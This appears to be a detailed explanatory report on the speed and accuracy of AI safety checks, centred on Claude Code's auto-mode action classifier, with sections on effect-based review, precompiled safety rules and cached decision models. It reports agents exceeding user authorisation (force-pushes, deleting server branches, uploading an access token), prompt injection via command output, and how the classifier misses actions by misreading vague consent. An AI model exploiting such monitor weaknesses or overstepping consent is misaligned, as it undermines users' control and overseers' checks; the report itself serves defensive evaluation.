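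Other measurements, made by the models' own developers, show that the fastest guard models are easily fast enough to screen text as it streams. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports 26 ms for a very small model that came within 1.7 points of the best competitor at recognising harmful prompts. The competitors that scored higher overall had 23 to 90 times as many parameters. Guard models that write out their reasoning are far slower. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), a model with eight billion parameters took 4.4 s per query when it did so. A version that reasoned without producing text took 0.34 s and was about equally accurate. Both scored roughly eight points higher than Llama Guard 3, which gives its verdict without reasoning.

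Even the largest reviewer models still have difficulty applying policies they have never seen. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading language models and five guard models a conversation and a policy, and asked which rules the conversation violated. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases. This fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. The scoring is strict because a policy contains about 21 rules on average and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, 97% accuracy on each rule would produce a score of about 54%, and 90.5% accuracy would produce about 13%. A chatbot that only has to decide whether to stop does not need the complete list of violated rules, so these figures overstate the difficulty of its task.

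In other languages, a larger model helps but does not close the gap. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) compared two sizes of Llama Guard 3 in six languages, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 5 to 12 points higher than the 1-billion-parameter version in every language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model with versions of 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Averaged over all language groups, the larger version had a lower false-positive rate (19.2% versus 23.9%) but a slightly higher miss rate (2.5% versus 1.9%). The smaller version wrongly flagged about two-thirds of safe prompts in its two weakest language groups, which were also the larger version's weakest. The developers attribute the weakness in those two groups to gaps in the training data, which a larger model trained on the same data would inherit.

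## The action check in Claude Code: a fast filter followed by a slower review

A coding agent develops software by running commands on its user's computer, where one wrong command can delete data or publish a password. The agent's software can hold back a command until a safety check finishes, just as a chatbot can hold back text, so a slow check delays the work without making it less safe. These delays add up because an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session.

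Claude Code originally asked its users to approve almost every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and argues that people who receive so many stop paying close attention. Users who tired of the requests could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to configure, or turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced another option on March 24, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

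### One command through auto mode

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a software project, and it may exist on the user's computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, the agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, describes the steps that such a command now goes through:

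1. The software compares the command with fixed rules that the user or the user's organisation has written. A deny rule blocks a command, an ask rule sends it to the user, and an allow rule normally lets it run at once. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
2. Actions that change nothing, such as listing the branches, run without review. So do most edits inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control. Deleting branches on a server fits neither description.
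3. The classifier, a second language model, receives the command and answers with a single token, to block it or let it run. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the answer is to block, the same model examines the case again and writes out its reasoning. It compares the command with a list of forbidden actions, then with a list of exceptions, and finally asks whether the user authorised it. The deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the classifier blocks it.
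5. The agent receives the denial with a reason. It can look for a safer way to continue or ask the user.

The one-token filter uses little computation, but the model that runs it is not small. In March it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a full-sized language model, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. The short answer saves time because a language model processes its input in parallel but produces its output one token at a time. At 50 tokens per second, 300 tokens of reasoning would take 6 s and a single token 0.02 s. The two passes have the same input except for the final instruction, so the second can reuse almost all the processing from the first. Anthropic's engineering post gives no measured latency for either pass.

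The first two steps are even faster, but the classifier never checks the actions they allow. For example, a narrow allow rule for a test command also approves that command with an argument the rule's author did not foresee. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands (typed instructions that start programs) and sends nearly all of these commands to the classifier. Commands that would have started instantly must then wait for the classifier's decision.

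### What the classifier receives

The classifier's input includes the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that developers write for the agent. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations because an agent can produce persuasive but wrong ones, for example that the user has implicitly approved an action. It also leaves out the output of earlier commands because files and web pages may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). A separate probe scans that output and, if it looks suspicious, adds a warning for the agent.

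The omissions also remove useful evidence. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier receives the command but not the lookup result, so it cannot check whether the number is correct or made up. The current version restores a few such facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software itself checks whether the project contains any and passes the answer to the classifier.

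Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the command output made the classifier worse at detecting unauthorised actions. Removing the user's messages produced the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The messages are therefore necessary for recognising consent, although most of the classifier's misses also come from misjudging consent.

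### Repeated denials

Auto mode pauses and asks the user for approval after three denials in a row or twenty in total. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes. The limit is necessary because the agent may respond to each denial with a new attempt, and every attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, then saw the agent continue with a different approach and could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary.

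Some runs, such as automated overnight jobs, have no user to ask. The March version ended such a run when it reached the limit on denials. According to the current documentation, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working. This avoids losing a long job to a few false alarms, but it also removes the handover that would otherwise end a series of denials.

If the classifier returns no usable verdict, the software blocks the action.

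### How the two passes change the error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the full pipeline. The real overeager actions in the table are cases where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test | Filter alone | Full pipeline | Share of the filter's flags released by the second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives in 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
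| Misses in 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| Misses in 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% |

The second pass cannot recover what the filter misses, and it adds misses of its own. If the filter misses a share m of dangerous actions and the second pass releases a share r of those the filter caught, the pipeline misses

m + (1 − m)·r = 0.066 + 0.934 × 0.111 ≈ 0.17.

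The filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass upholds about 4.7% of those flags, so the combined false positive rate is 0.085 × 0.047, or about 0.4%.

The slower pass therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the misses on real overeager actions. The system would still have missed 11% of these actions if only the filter had been perfect, and 6.6% if only the second pass had been. The second pass's extra reasoning made the system block far fewer acceptable actions, but also made it somewhat less safe.

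The trade still makes sense for most users. If one reviewed action in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the filter alone would stop 93 of the 100 dangerous ones but block about 8,500 harmless ones. The full pipeline would stop 83 and block about 400. The filter alone would reach the limit of twenty denials after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with 5,000 for the pipeline. Long sessions that used only the filter would therefore keep returning to manual approval.

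With only 52 real cases, the miss rates are very uncertain. A rate of 17% corresponds to nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 11% in the table represents about five actions that the second pass released. The filter's 6.6% corresponds to 3.4 actions, so it is probably an average over repeated runs. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The false-positive rate has a much larger sample, but the sample comes from Anthropic employees, whose work may not be typical.

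### Vague consent read as permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for a shared project). The agent tried to force-push, which replaces the project's history on the server and can destroy colleagues' work. The request was related to the action but did not cover overwriting history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the next.

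More reasoning can increase misses because the second pass looks for reasons to release a flagged action, and a long conversation usually contains something that resembles consent. The filter, by contrast, is instructed to block when in doubt. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The current rules narrow what counts as consent. Anthropic's configuration guide says "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. To lift a block, a user must name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite. An approval normally covers one action.

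Anthropic requires the classifier to block any action that sends private data to outside parties, whatever the user has said. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule prevents errors about consent for these actions, but it also blocks some genuine requests. It would not be practical for deletions, which are a normal part of software work.

### Auto mode compared with human approval

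Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is much safer than having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment on how carefully people review actions.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. It never ran the command, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

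| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so a second review by someone equally inattentive would have added almost nothing.

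The artificial setting probably made people look worse than they are at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they may have concentrated on the coding task. The test also suited the classifier, which typically errs by misreading consent, because the commands the experimenters inserted had no connection to anything the testers asked for. The post does not report how many harmless commands either side blocked or how many different dangerous commands the experiment used. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it announced the new default in the same post.

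To support the experiment, Anthropic reports that by August users were approving 97% of permission requests but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. The high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous.

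Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Independent research supports the claim that approval requests often fail, but does not measure how auto mode compares. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agent incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code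 users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may therefore have shifted some of their supervision from approving single commands to watching the agent's overall direction, which the experiment with 1,053 testers could not capture.

### Hardening and the current default

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others for a second test. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a project is public or contains unsaved work. Among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

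The result is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. The 7% cannot replace the 17% from March, because Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, while the 52 earlier cases were well-meant actions with doubtful consent. The August post gives no new result for those 52 cases.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test could show at most a very small benefit from the action check.

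Auto mode left preview on July 10 and became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. The current documentation lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, although organisations can turn it off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Reviewing effects instead of commands

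Apollo's test suggests that better information can reduce misses without more reasoning. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by showing the reviewer what a command does. In its example, a command tells a program called make to remove old build files and rebuild the software. A file in the project determines what make deletes. In one project make removes only files that it can regenerate, but in another it removes the source code and its entire history, so a reviewer that sees only the command cannot tell which will happen.

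The Caper system saves a snapshot of its sandbox's files before running each shell command there without network access. It records which files the command changes, which password files it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

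The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. The other set has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these 102 tasks has a harmless counterpart with the same request and command but a safe tool.

| Reviewer | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-damage tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
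|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode's rules and classifier prompts | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code, replacing the classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The second row used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, not Claude models, so it does not measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. The third row used the same two models, so comparing the two rows is still informative. On the hidden-damage tasks, auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of cases and its harmless twin equally often, as expected if the reviewer cannot tell them apart. These tasks hide the damage by design, so 62.7% is not an estimate of how often ordinary commands cause harm.

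To separate the value of the effects report from that of the model, Wu and colleagues gave the same reviewer different information about the hidden-damage tasks:

| Information given to the reviewer | Tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
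| Command and observed effects, without the conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them in a trial run, but the reviewer's predictions were so uncertain that it also blocked most of the harmless tools. The trial run helped mainly because it could show that a suspicious command was harmless.

In the last row, the reviewer did better without the user's request, which is surprising. A plausible explanation is that the reviewer sometimes treated the user's request to run the tool as consent to whatever the tool did. That would be the same error as in Anthropic's misses. But this result does not show that a reviewer should ignore the conversation, because the damage in these tasks was never something the user wanted, whereas real users often ask an agent to delete files.

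Caper was also more intrusive than its 1% false-block rate suggests. On SABER, it blocked 23.7% of all commands, compared with 10.1% for auto mode. The share of tasks completed safely was 48.6% with Caper and 57.4% without any reviewer. SABER has no harmless twins, so the number of unnecessary blocks is unknown.

Caper's reviewer took a median of 3.2 s per command, and 6.4 s or less for 95% of commands. The sandbox added about 0.5 s for an approved command and 1.5 s for a blocked one. With about ten reviews per SABER task, the agent spent more than half a minute of each task waiting. The same reviewer without the effects report took 3.3 s, so nearly all the delay came from the language model. Two guard models in the same test answered in 0.3 and 0.6 s, but 16.0% and 18.6% of SABER tasks ended in harm when they were used. CARE, a checker that relies mostly on fixed rules, took almost no time,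 and 15.0% of tasks ended in harm, about the same as with auto mode's classifier.

A fast text filter in front of Caper would not easily reduce this delay, because commands with hidden effects would pass the filter and skip the trial run.

Caper also cannot observe what happens on other computers. Anthropic lists three incidents from its own log: an agent deleted branches on a server, uploaded an employee's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. In a sandbox without network access, all three would appear only as failed connection attempts. The reviewer could still block them based on the destination and the command, but it would again be judging what the agent intended to do rather than the effect. Wu and colleagues ran each task once and did not test tools that behave differently on a second run.

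### Few written rules have a matching control

Fixed permission rules could avoid much of this uncertainty, because they take almost no time and require no judgment. But Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, found that they can express only a small share of the security rules developers write. She used a language model to identify 870 security rules in CLAUDE.md files from 481 public projects, then compared them with the controls that Claude Code provides without extra programming, such as deny rules and sandbox settings.

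The share of rules with a matching control depends on how close the match has to be. The language model found a match for 16.6% of the rules. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 passages and estimated 4.4% under the strictest standard, with a margin of error from 2.6% to 6.7%. A strict match has to cover the action, its target, any conditions and whose approval it requires, without also blocking many safe actions. The practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules they both considered security-related, so the low figure does not come from one person's judgment.

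The following examples are based on rules in the study:

| Written rule | Can a built-in control enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Never publish the package | Yes, a deny rule can block the publishing command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes, an ask rule can require approval each time |
| Publish the package only for a release | No, a permission rule cannot recognise a release |
| Never commit passwords or access tokens | No, the controls match commands and file locations, not file contents |
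| Never log passwords or a customer's location | No, no control inspects what a program writes to its logs |

Yan's method found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a file, because it searched for words such as "never" and "must". Most of the projects were also new and little known, so the percentages may not hold for large, established ones. The percentages also do not mean that the other rules are unprotected, since a team can write its own checks or scan for passwords before each release.

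Auto mode adds some protection for rules without a matching control, because its classifier receives the CLAUDE.md file. A rule against committing passwords then influences both the agent and the classifier. But both can misinterpret the rule, and most edits inside the project skip the classifier. If CLAUDE.md bans an insecure programming function, the classifier usually won't stop the agent from writing that function into a project file.

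Instructions given in conversation are even less dependable. If a user types "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block, but the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Deny rules apply in every mode, even when the user has switched off the classifier and all routine approval requests.

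## Rules written in advance by language models, and decisions scored from a cache

A deny rule in Claude Code blocks a command without delay, but someone has to write it first. A large language model can do part of this work before deployment, when its response time doesn't matter, by turning a general principle into conditions that a simple program can check within milliseconds. The resulting rule set is cached like the tables for aircraft collision avoidance, but it contains if-then rules instead of scores for every combination of inputs.

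### One rule, from a sentence to an action

A computer cannot check the principle "keep a safe distance" until someone defines "safe". *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to illustrate a planner that chooses one of five actions for a car: change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, speed up, slow down, or carry on.

The principle first has to refer to quantities the car can measure. Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s, 25 m behind another car driving at 15 m/s. The time headway, the distance divided by the car's own speed, is 25/20 = 1.25 s. The time to collision is 25/(20 − 15) = 5 s. OpenAI's GPT-4o then uses one of seven templates to write the rule "if the time headway is below τ, slow down", without setting a value for τ.

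The number comes from recorded driving data, not from the language model. The software can use a fixed value such as a speed limit, a percentile, or a distance from the average:

τ = μ + ζσ

Here μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and ζ sets how unusual a value must be. If recorded headways average 2.1 s with a standard deviation of 0.6 s, and ζ is −1, the threshold is 1.5 s. The car's headway of 1.25 s is below that, so the rule applies. The software also compares how often values on each side of the threshold led to unsafe outcomes, to decide which side is dangerous. The published formula for this step maximises the absolute difference between the two sides, which is the same whichever side is more dangerous, so a working version must also use the sign of the difference.

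At run time, several rules may apply at once. Each has a score f between 0 and 1 that combines its relevance to the scene, its preference for the action and its stored confidence. The planner combines the rules that recommend the same action:

support for an action = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…

If two rules for slowing down have scores of 0.6 and 0.5, their combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which outweighs a single rule for changing lanes with a score of 0.7.

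Finally, the planner predicts what would happen after each of the best-supported actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If the car in the example keeps its speed, it reaches the car in front after 5 s. If it slows down at 2 m/s², it matches the other car's speed after 2.5 s, with 18.75 m still between them. This check guards against rules that apply but recommend the wrong action. When Cui and colleagues replaced their learned prediction with the assumption that every vehicle keeps a constant speed, the share of simulated highway episodes with a collision rose from 5.7% to 8.5%.

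### How the rules are obtained

REINS first builds a map of how traffic variables influence one another, using driving data and the language model's suggestions. GPT-4o then writes a rule for each influence on the map. For highway driving, this produced 88 rules.

Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, start from general principles instead. Their system is for household robots whose harmless tasks become dangerous partway through. GPT-4o turned 20 safety principles into 14 situational and 6 temporal rules, which took two batches of queries and about an hour of human checking. A situational rule applies when the robot's next action would be unsafe in the current state. A temporal rule applies to a state that the robot must correct before it finishes, such as an open refrigerator.

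The situational rule about clean food surfaces has three parts:

- **State:** a surface or container is dusty or stained.
- **Intended action:** the robot's next step is to place food on or in it.
- **Resolved when:** the surface or container is neither dusty nor stained, before the robot places the food.

These conditions are either true or false, so the rule needs no numerical threshold. It also refers to categories instead of particular objects, so it covers an apple on a plate as well as a peach on a countertop.

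REGUARD, described by Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, moves the slow work offline without a language model. It protects neural networks that control computer networks: Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage decides how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers. A search program looks for conditions e in which the neural network performs much worse than the best of several simple, established methods. It maximises the gap

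R(e) = J(best simple method, e) − J(neural network, e)

where J is the total reward, for example for high throughput with little delay. On a connection so bad that nothing works, both rewards are low and the gap is small, so the search concentrates on failures that were avoidable. In one example, a fast link occasionally lost packets. Sage slowed down so much that it achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a conventional method.

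REGUARD then compares what the two methods did in such conditions and labels each of the neural network's decisions as acceptable, too aggressive or too cautious. A rule learner looks for combinations of measurements that predict these labels, using percentiles from normal operation as thresholds. One rule for Pensieve limits the video to less than 750 kbit/s when the playback buffer and a recent download speed are both in the lowest 10% of normal values, a recent delay is in the highest 5%, and the next piece of video is in the largest 10%. If these four conditions were independent, they would all hold in one of 20,000 normal moments. They tend to occur together, so the true share is higher, but the rule should still rarely interfere with normal streaming.

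REGUARD also limits what a rule can do. For Sage, a matching rule raises or lowers the neural network's output by a fixed step. For Pensieve and Park, it excludes some choices, and the system uses whichever remaining choice the neural network ranks highest. The limit for Sage applies to each decision separately, so repeated changes can compound. If each step raised the sending rate by 5%, a rule that kept matching would double the rate, relative to Sage's own choices, in about 14 decisions, or 0.14 s.

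### Speed and safety at run time

| | REINS | Household memory | REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked at each decision | traffic variables, then the predicted outcome of the best actions | objects, their states and the robot's next intended action | current network measurements |
| Time needed | 1.9–4.6 ms on average | two calls to vision-language models; no time in ms given | for Sage, 48–50% of each 10 ms interval, up from 41% without rules |
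| Safety or performance result | 5.7% of highway episodes with a collision | 48.7% of tasks completed safely | 79–85% of the gap removed in the hardest conditions |
| Baseline | 12.8% for the best competing planner | 18.4% without the memory, 30.2% with safety prompts | the same neural network without rules |
| If no rule matches | asks a language model for a new rule and meanwhile uses a fallback | robot continues as planned | neural network's decision stands |

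REINS had about half as many collisions as the best competitor, Plan-R1, in all six of its tests, two of which used recorded traffic from German roads. But the 5.7% collision rate was measured after the system had kept adding rules for 1,000 episodes. With only the 88 rules compiled in advance, 9.6% of episodes had a collision, so those rules account for a little less than half of the improvement over Plan-R1. Each episode lasts 20 s, so even a 5.7% rate means about one collision every six minutes of driving. Cui and colleagues made the traffic deliberately difficult and acknowledge that such rates are far too high for real roads. They also gave every planner exact positions and speeds, so the tests don't include perception errors.

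The rules written by the language model did better than hand-written rules, under which 11.2% of highway episodes had a collision. That comparison depends on how much effort went into the hand-written rules. The latency comparison is harder to interpret because one competitor, which consults a language model while driving, is listed at 5.9 ms, even though Cui and colleagues put a single query at several seconds. The measurements therefore cannot include the queries, so they don't show how much time the precompiled rules save. Two classical planners without a language model took about as long as REINS.

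For the household robot, only the rule check is fast. After every action, a second vision-language model must update a list of objects and their states, because the robot can't apply a rule about clean surfaces unless the dust has been recorded. Together, the two models produce about 122 tokens per step, which would take 2.4 s at 50 tokens per second. Without this memory, the robot produces 40 tokens per step (0.8 s), or 140 (2.8 s) when safety prompts make it reason about hazards at every step. Such delays are acceptable for wiping a plate, which stays dusty until the robot acts, but too long for catching a pan that is about to fall.

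The memory's main advantage over the safety prompts is that the robot still finishes its work. Using the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, the robot completed 71.3% of 150 simulated tasks with the memory, 57.6% with safety prompts and 69.3% with neither. However, nearly a third of the tasks it completed with the memory contained an unresolved hazard. With GPT-4o, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 35.3% to 66.2%. Sima and colleagues ran each test only once.

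REGUARD's results concern stalled videos and slow connections, not physical harm. Its main advantage is that it leaves the neural network unchanged. Retraining the network on difficult conditions often made it worse in normal ones, and for Sage the performance gap in normal conditions grew up to fifteenfold. With REGUARD's rules, the gap in normal conditions shrank by 19–36%. The published latencies are only averages.

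### When no rule matches

Sima and colleagues estimate that their 20 rules cover about 80% of the 388 hazards in the household benchmark, which leaves nearly 80 hazards without a rule. In those cases the memory stays inactive, as it does when there is no danger. Adding rules alone cannot close some of these gaps, because the system's vocabulary has only eight states, such as "hot", "open" and "wet". It has no state for "cracked", so before writing a rule for cracked glass, engineers would have to add that state and make sure the perception model can recognise cracks.

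REGUARD has rules only for the kinds of failure its search has found. When Hè and colleagues tested the rules on difficult conditions generated by other methods, the rules removed 98.5% of the gap in one set of conditions for Sage but only 22% in one set for Pensieve. Repeating the search against the protected network helps, because it finds failures that the current rules miss. After two more rounds, the average gap that the search could find for Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%. Larger gaps could still exist. Hè and colleagues prove that their search comes close to the worst case only if the search program finds nearly the best solution, which they do not claim to guarantee.

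While driving, the REINS planner requests a new rule from the language model if no stored rule fits or if those that fit have low scores. This takes 1.59 s, and the simulated car makes a decision every 0.2 s, so about eight decisions pass before the rule is ready. The new rule is usually too late for the current scene but can help in the next similar one. If it fails its checks and no stored rule fits, the planner alerts a human to take over and chooses the action with the longest predicted time to collision.

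The share of decisions that led to a query fell from 70% in the first 250 highway episodes to 12.8% in the last 250. At the initial rate, with five decisions per second, five or six queries would be running at any time. Before storing a new rule, the system checks that all its conditions hold throughout the predicted future. Taken literally, this test would reject a good braking rule, because braking should end the short headway that activated it. The test makes sense only for conditions that describe a safe state, such as a time to collision of more than 2 s.

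### When a rule is present but not applied

The language model made about 39,000 proposals over the 1,000 episodes. About 80% passed the checks, but they included only 57 rules that were not already in memory. The rest of the accepted proposals, more than 99%, had the same structure as a stored rule. Overlapping queries about the same scene can explain only a small part of this repetition. Most queries apparently occurred because the planner did not retrieve a stored rule or scored it too low to use, rather than because a rule was missing.

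Adding a rule does not help if the system already has the right one and does not apply it, and more rules can even do harm. When Cui and colleagues made REINS apply all its rules everywhere instead of only the relevant ones, the highway collision rate rose from 5.7% to 8.1%.

In the household robot system, a rule could match correctly and still have too little effect. The full system also gives the robot's planning model instructions for resolving the hazard and an example. It completed 48.7% of tasks safely, compared with 28.1% when the planner received only the rule. The instructions themselves needed refinement. In a task that required storing detergent away from food, an early version told the robot to use another cabinet but didn't tell it to open the cabinet first, so the robot tried to put the detergent inside while the door was closed.

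Sima and colleagues also tested selecting rules by similarity instead of exact conditions. They converted descriptions of the scene and the rules into vectors, similar to those in the drone's cache of normal scenes, and gave the planner the two most similar rules. Safe completion fell to 24.0%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because this version always supplied two rules, even when none applied. Still, the result raises the question of whether a cached vector can capture what a rule requires.

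### Joint scoring and separate encoding

In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (September 2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested Certo, a decision model from their employer, AltSlate Labs, based on the language model Qwen3-4B. Certo assigns a probability to each permitted option instead of writing an answer. Every input included the rule, so any errors came from failing to apply it.

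In one example, the policy is to release a payment, except that a request past the deadline must be denied. Two requests are identical except that one is late. With joint scoring, the model reads the policy, the request and one option together, then repeats this for each other option. It can connect the words "past the deadline" with the exception and then with the option to deny, but it has to process every option again for each new request.

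With separate encoding, the model converts the policy and the request into one vector and each option into another. It then picks the option with the highest cosine similarity. The option vectors never change, so the system can compute them once and store them. Suppose the option to release has the vector (1, 0) and the option to deny has (0.6, 0.8). The two requests differ in only a few words, so their vectors might be (0.95, 0.31) for the one on time and (0.93, 0.37) for the late one. These numbers are invented, but they show what can go wrong:

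| Request | Similarity to "release" | Similarity to "deny" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.95 | 0.82 | release, correct |
| Late | 0.93 | 0.85 | release, wrong |

The deadline moved the vector in the right direction, but not far enough to change the decision.

Rajput and colleagues trained both versions with the same number of examples and steps. They tested each version on sorting messages by topic, where similarity is a good guide, and on making choices that depend on a stated rule. The table gives the share of correct choices.

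| Options | Messages, joint | Messages, separate | Rules, joint | Rules, separate | Latency, joint | Latency, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 52 ms | 46 ms |
| 17 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.24 | – | – |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.57 | – | – | 135 ms | 46 ms |
| 77 | 0.65 | 0.42 | – | – | 242 ms | 46 ms |

With 17 options, separate encoding got one in four rule-dependent choices right, compared with 6% for guessing. A variant that stores a vector for every token got 8% right.

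The speed advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the joint version processed the policy and the request again for each option. If it processed them once and reused the result, as Claude Code's two-pass check does, its latency would grow more slowly with the number of options. The researchers did not measure this.

A cascade combined the two methods. Separate encoding shortlisted some of the 17 options, and joint scoring chose from the shortlist. But a five-option shortlist included the option required by the rule in only 72% of cases, and a ten-option one in 80%, so joint scoring could not choose the right option in the remaining cases.

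### Training the cached version to follow rules

Even with separate encoding, the model reads the policy and the request together, so it could still apply a rule and work out the right decision before it produces the vector. Rajput and colleagues therefore trained the cached version on pairs of requests like the payment example, in which changing one condition reverses the correct answer.

Training raised the share of pairs with both answers correct from 30% to 98.7% on new artificial rules, and the model also handled rules in unfamiliar wording almost perfectly. It did less well when rules combined two kinds of condition, with 73% correct, up from 42% before training.

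These tests do not show whether the model learned to follow the stated rule, because they changed the facts but kept the rule the same. The model may have learned instead that "past the deadline" usually means "deny". A better test would keep the request late but change the policy so that late payments must be released. A model that follows the rule would then change its answer. The researchers call this the decisive test but have not yet run it.

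The training had no convincing benefit on real rules. The company's internal benchmark contains questions about insurance, policies and contracts. On 36 short multiple-choice questions, the cached version got 18 right (50%) both before and after the training, while joint scoring got 31 right (86%). The 95% confidence interval for this difference is 17 to 56 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. On 29 harder questions, joint scoring got 19 right and the cached version got 14, a difference that could be due to chance. On 24 yes-or-no questions, the two versions scored nearly the same.

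For 38 of the 67 hard questions, the document was too long for the model's input, so the software cut off the end. Joint scoring places the option there, so the option was lost and accuracy fell to 8%. The 29 questions discussed above are the ones that fit.

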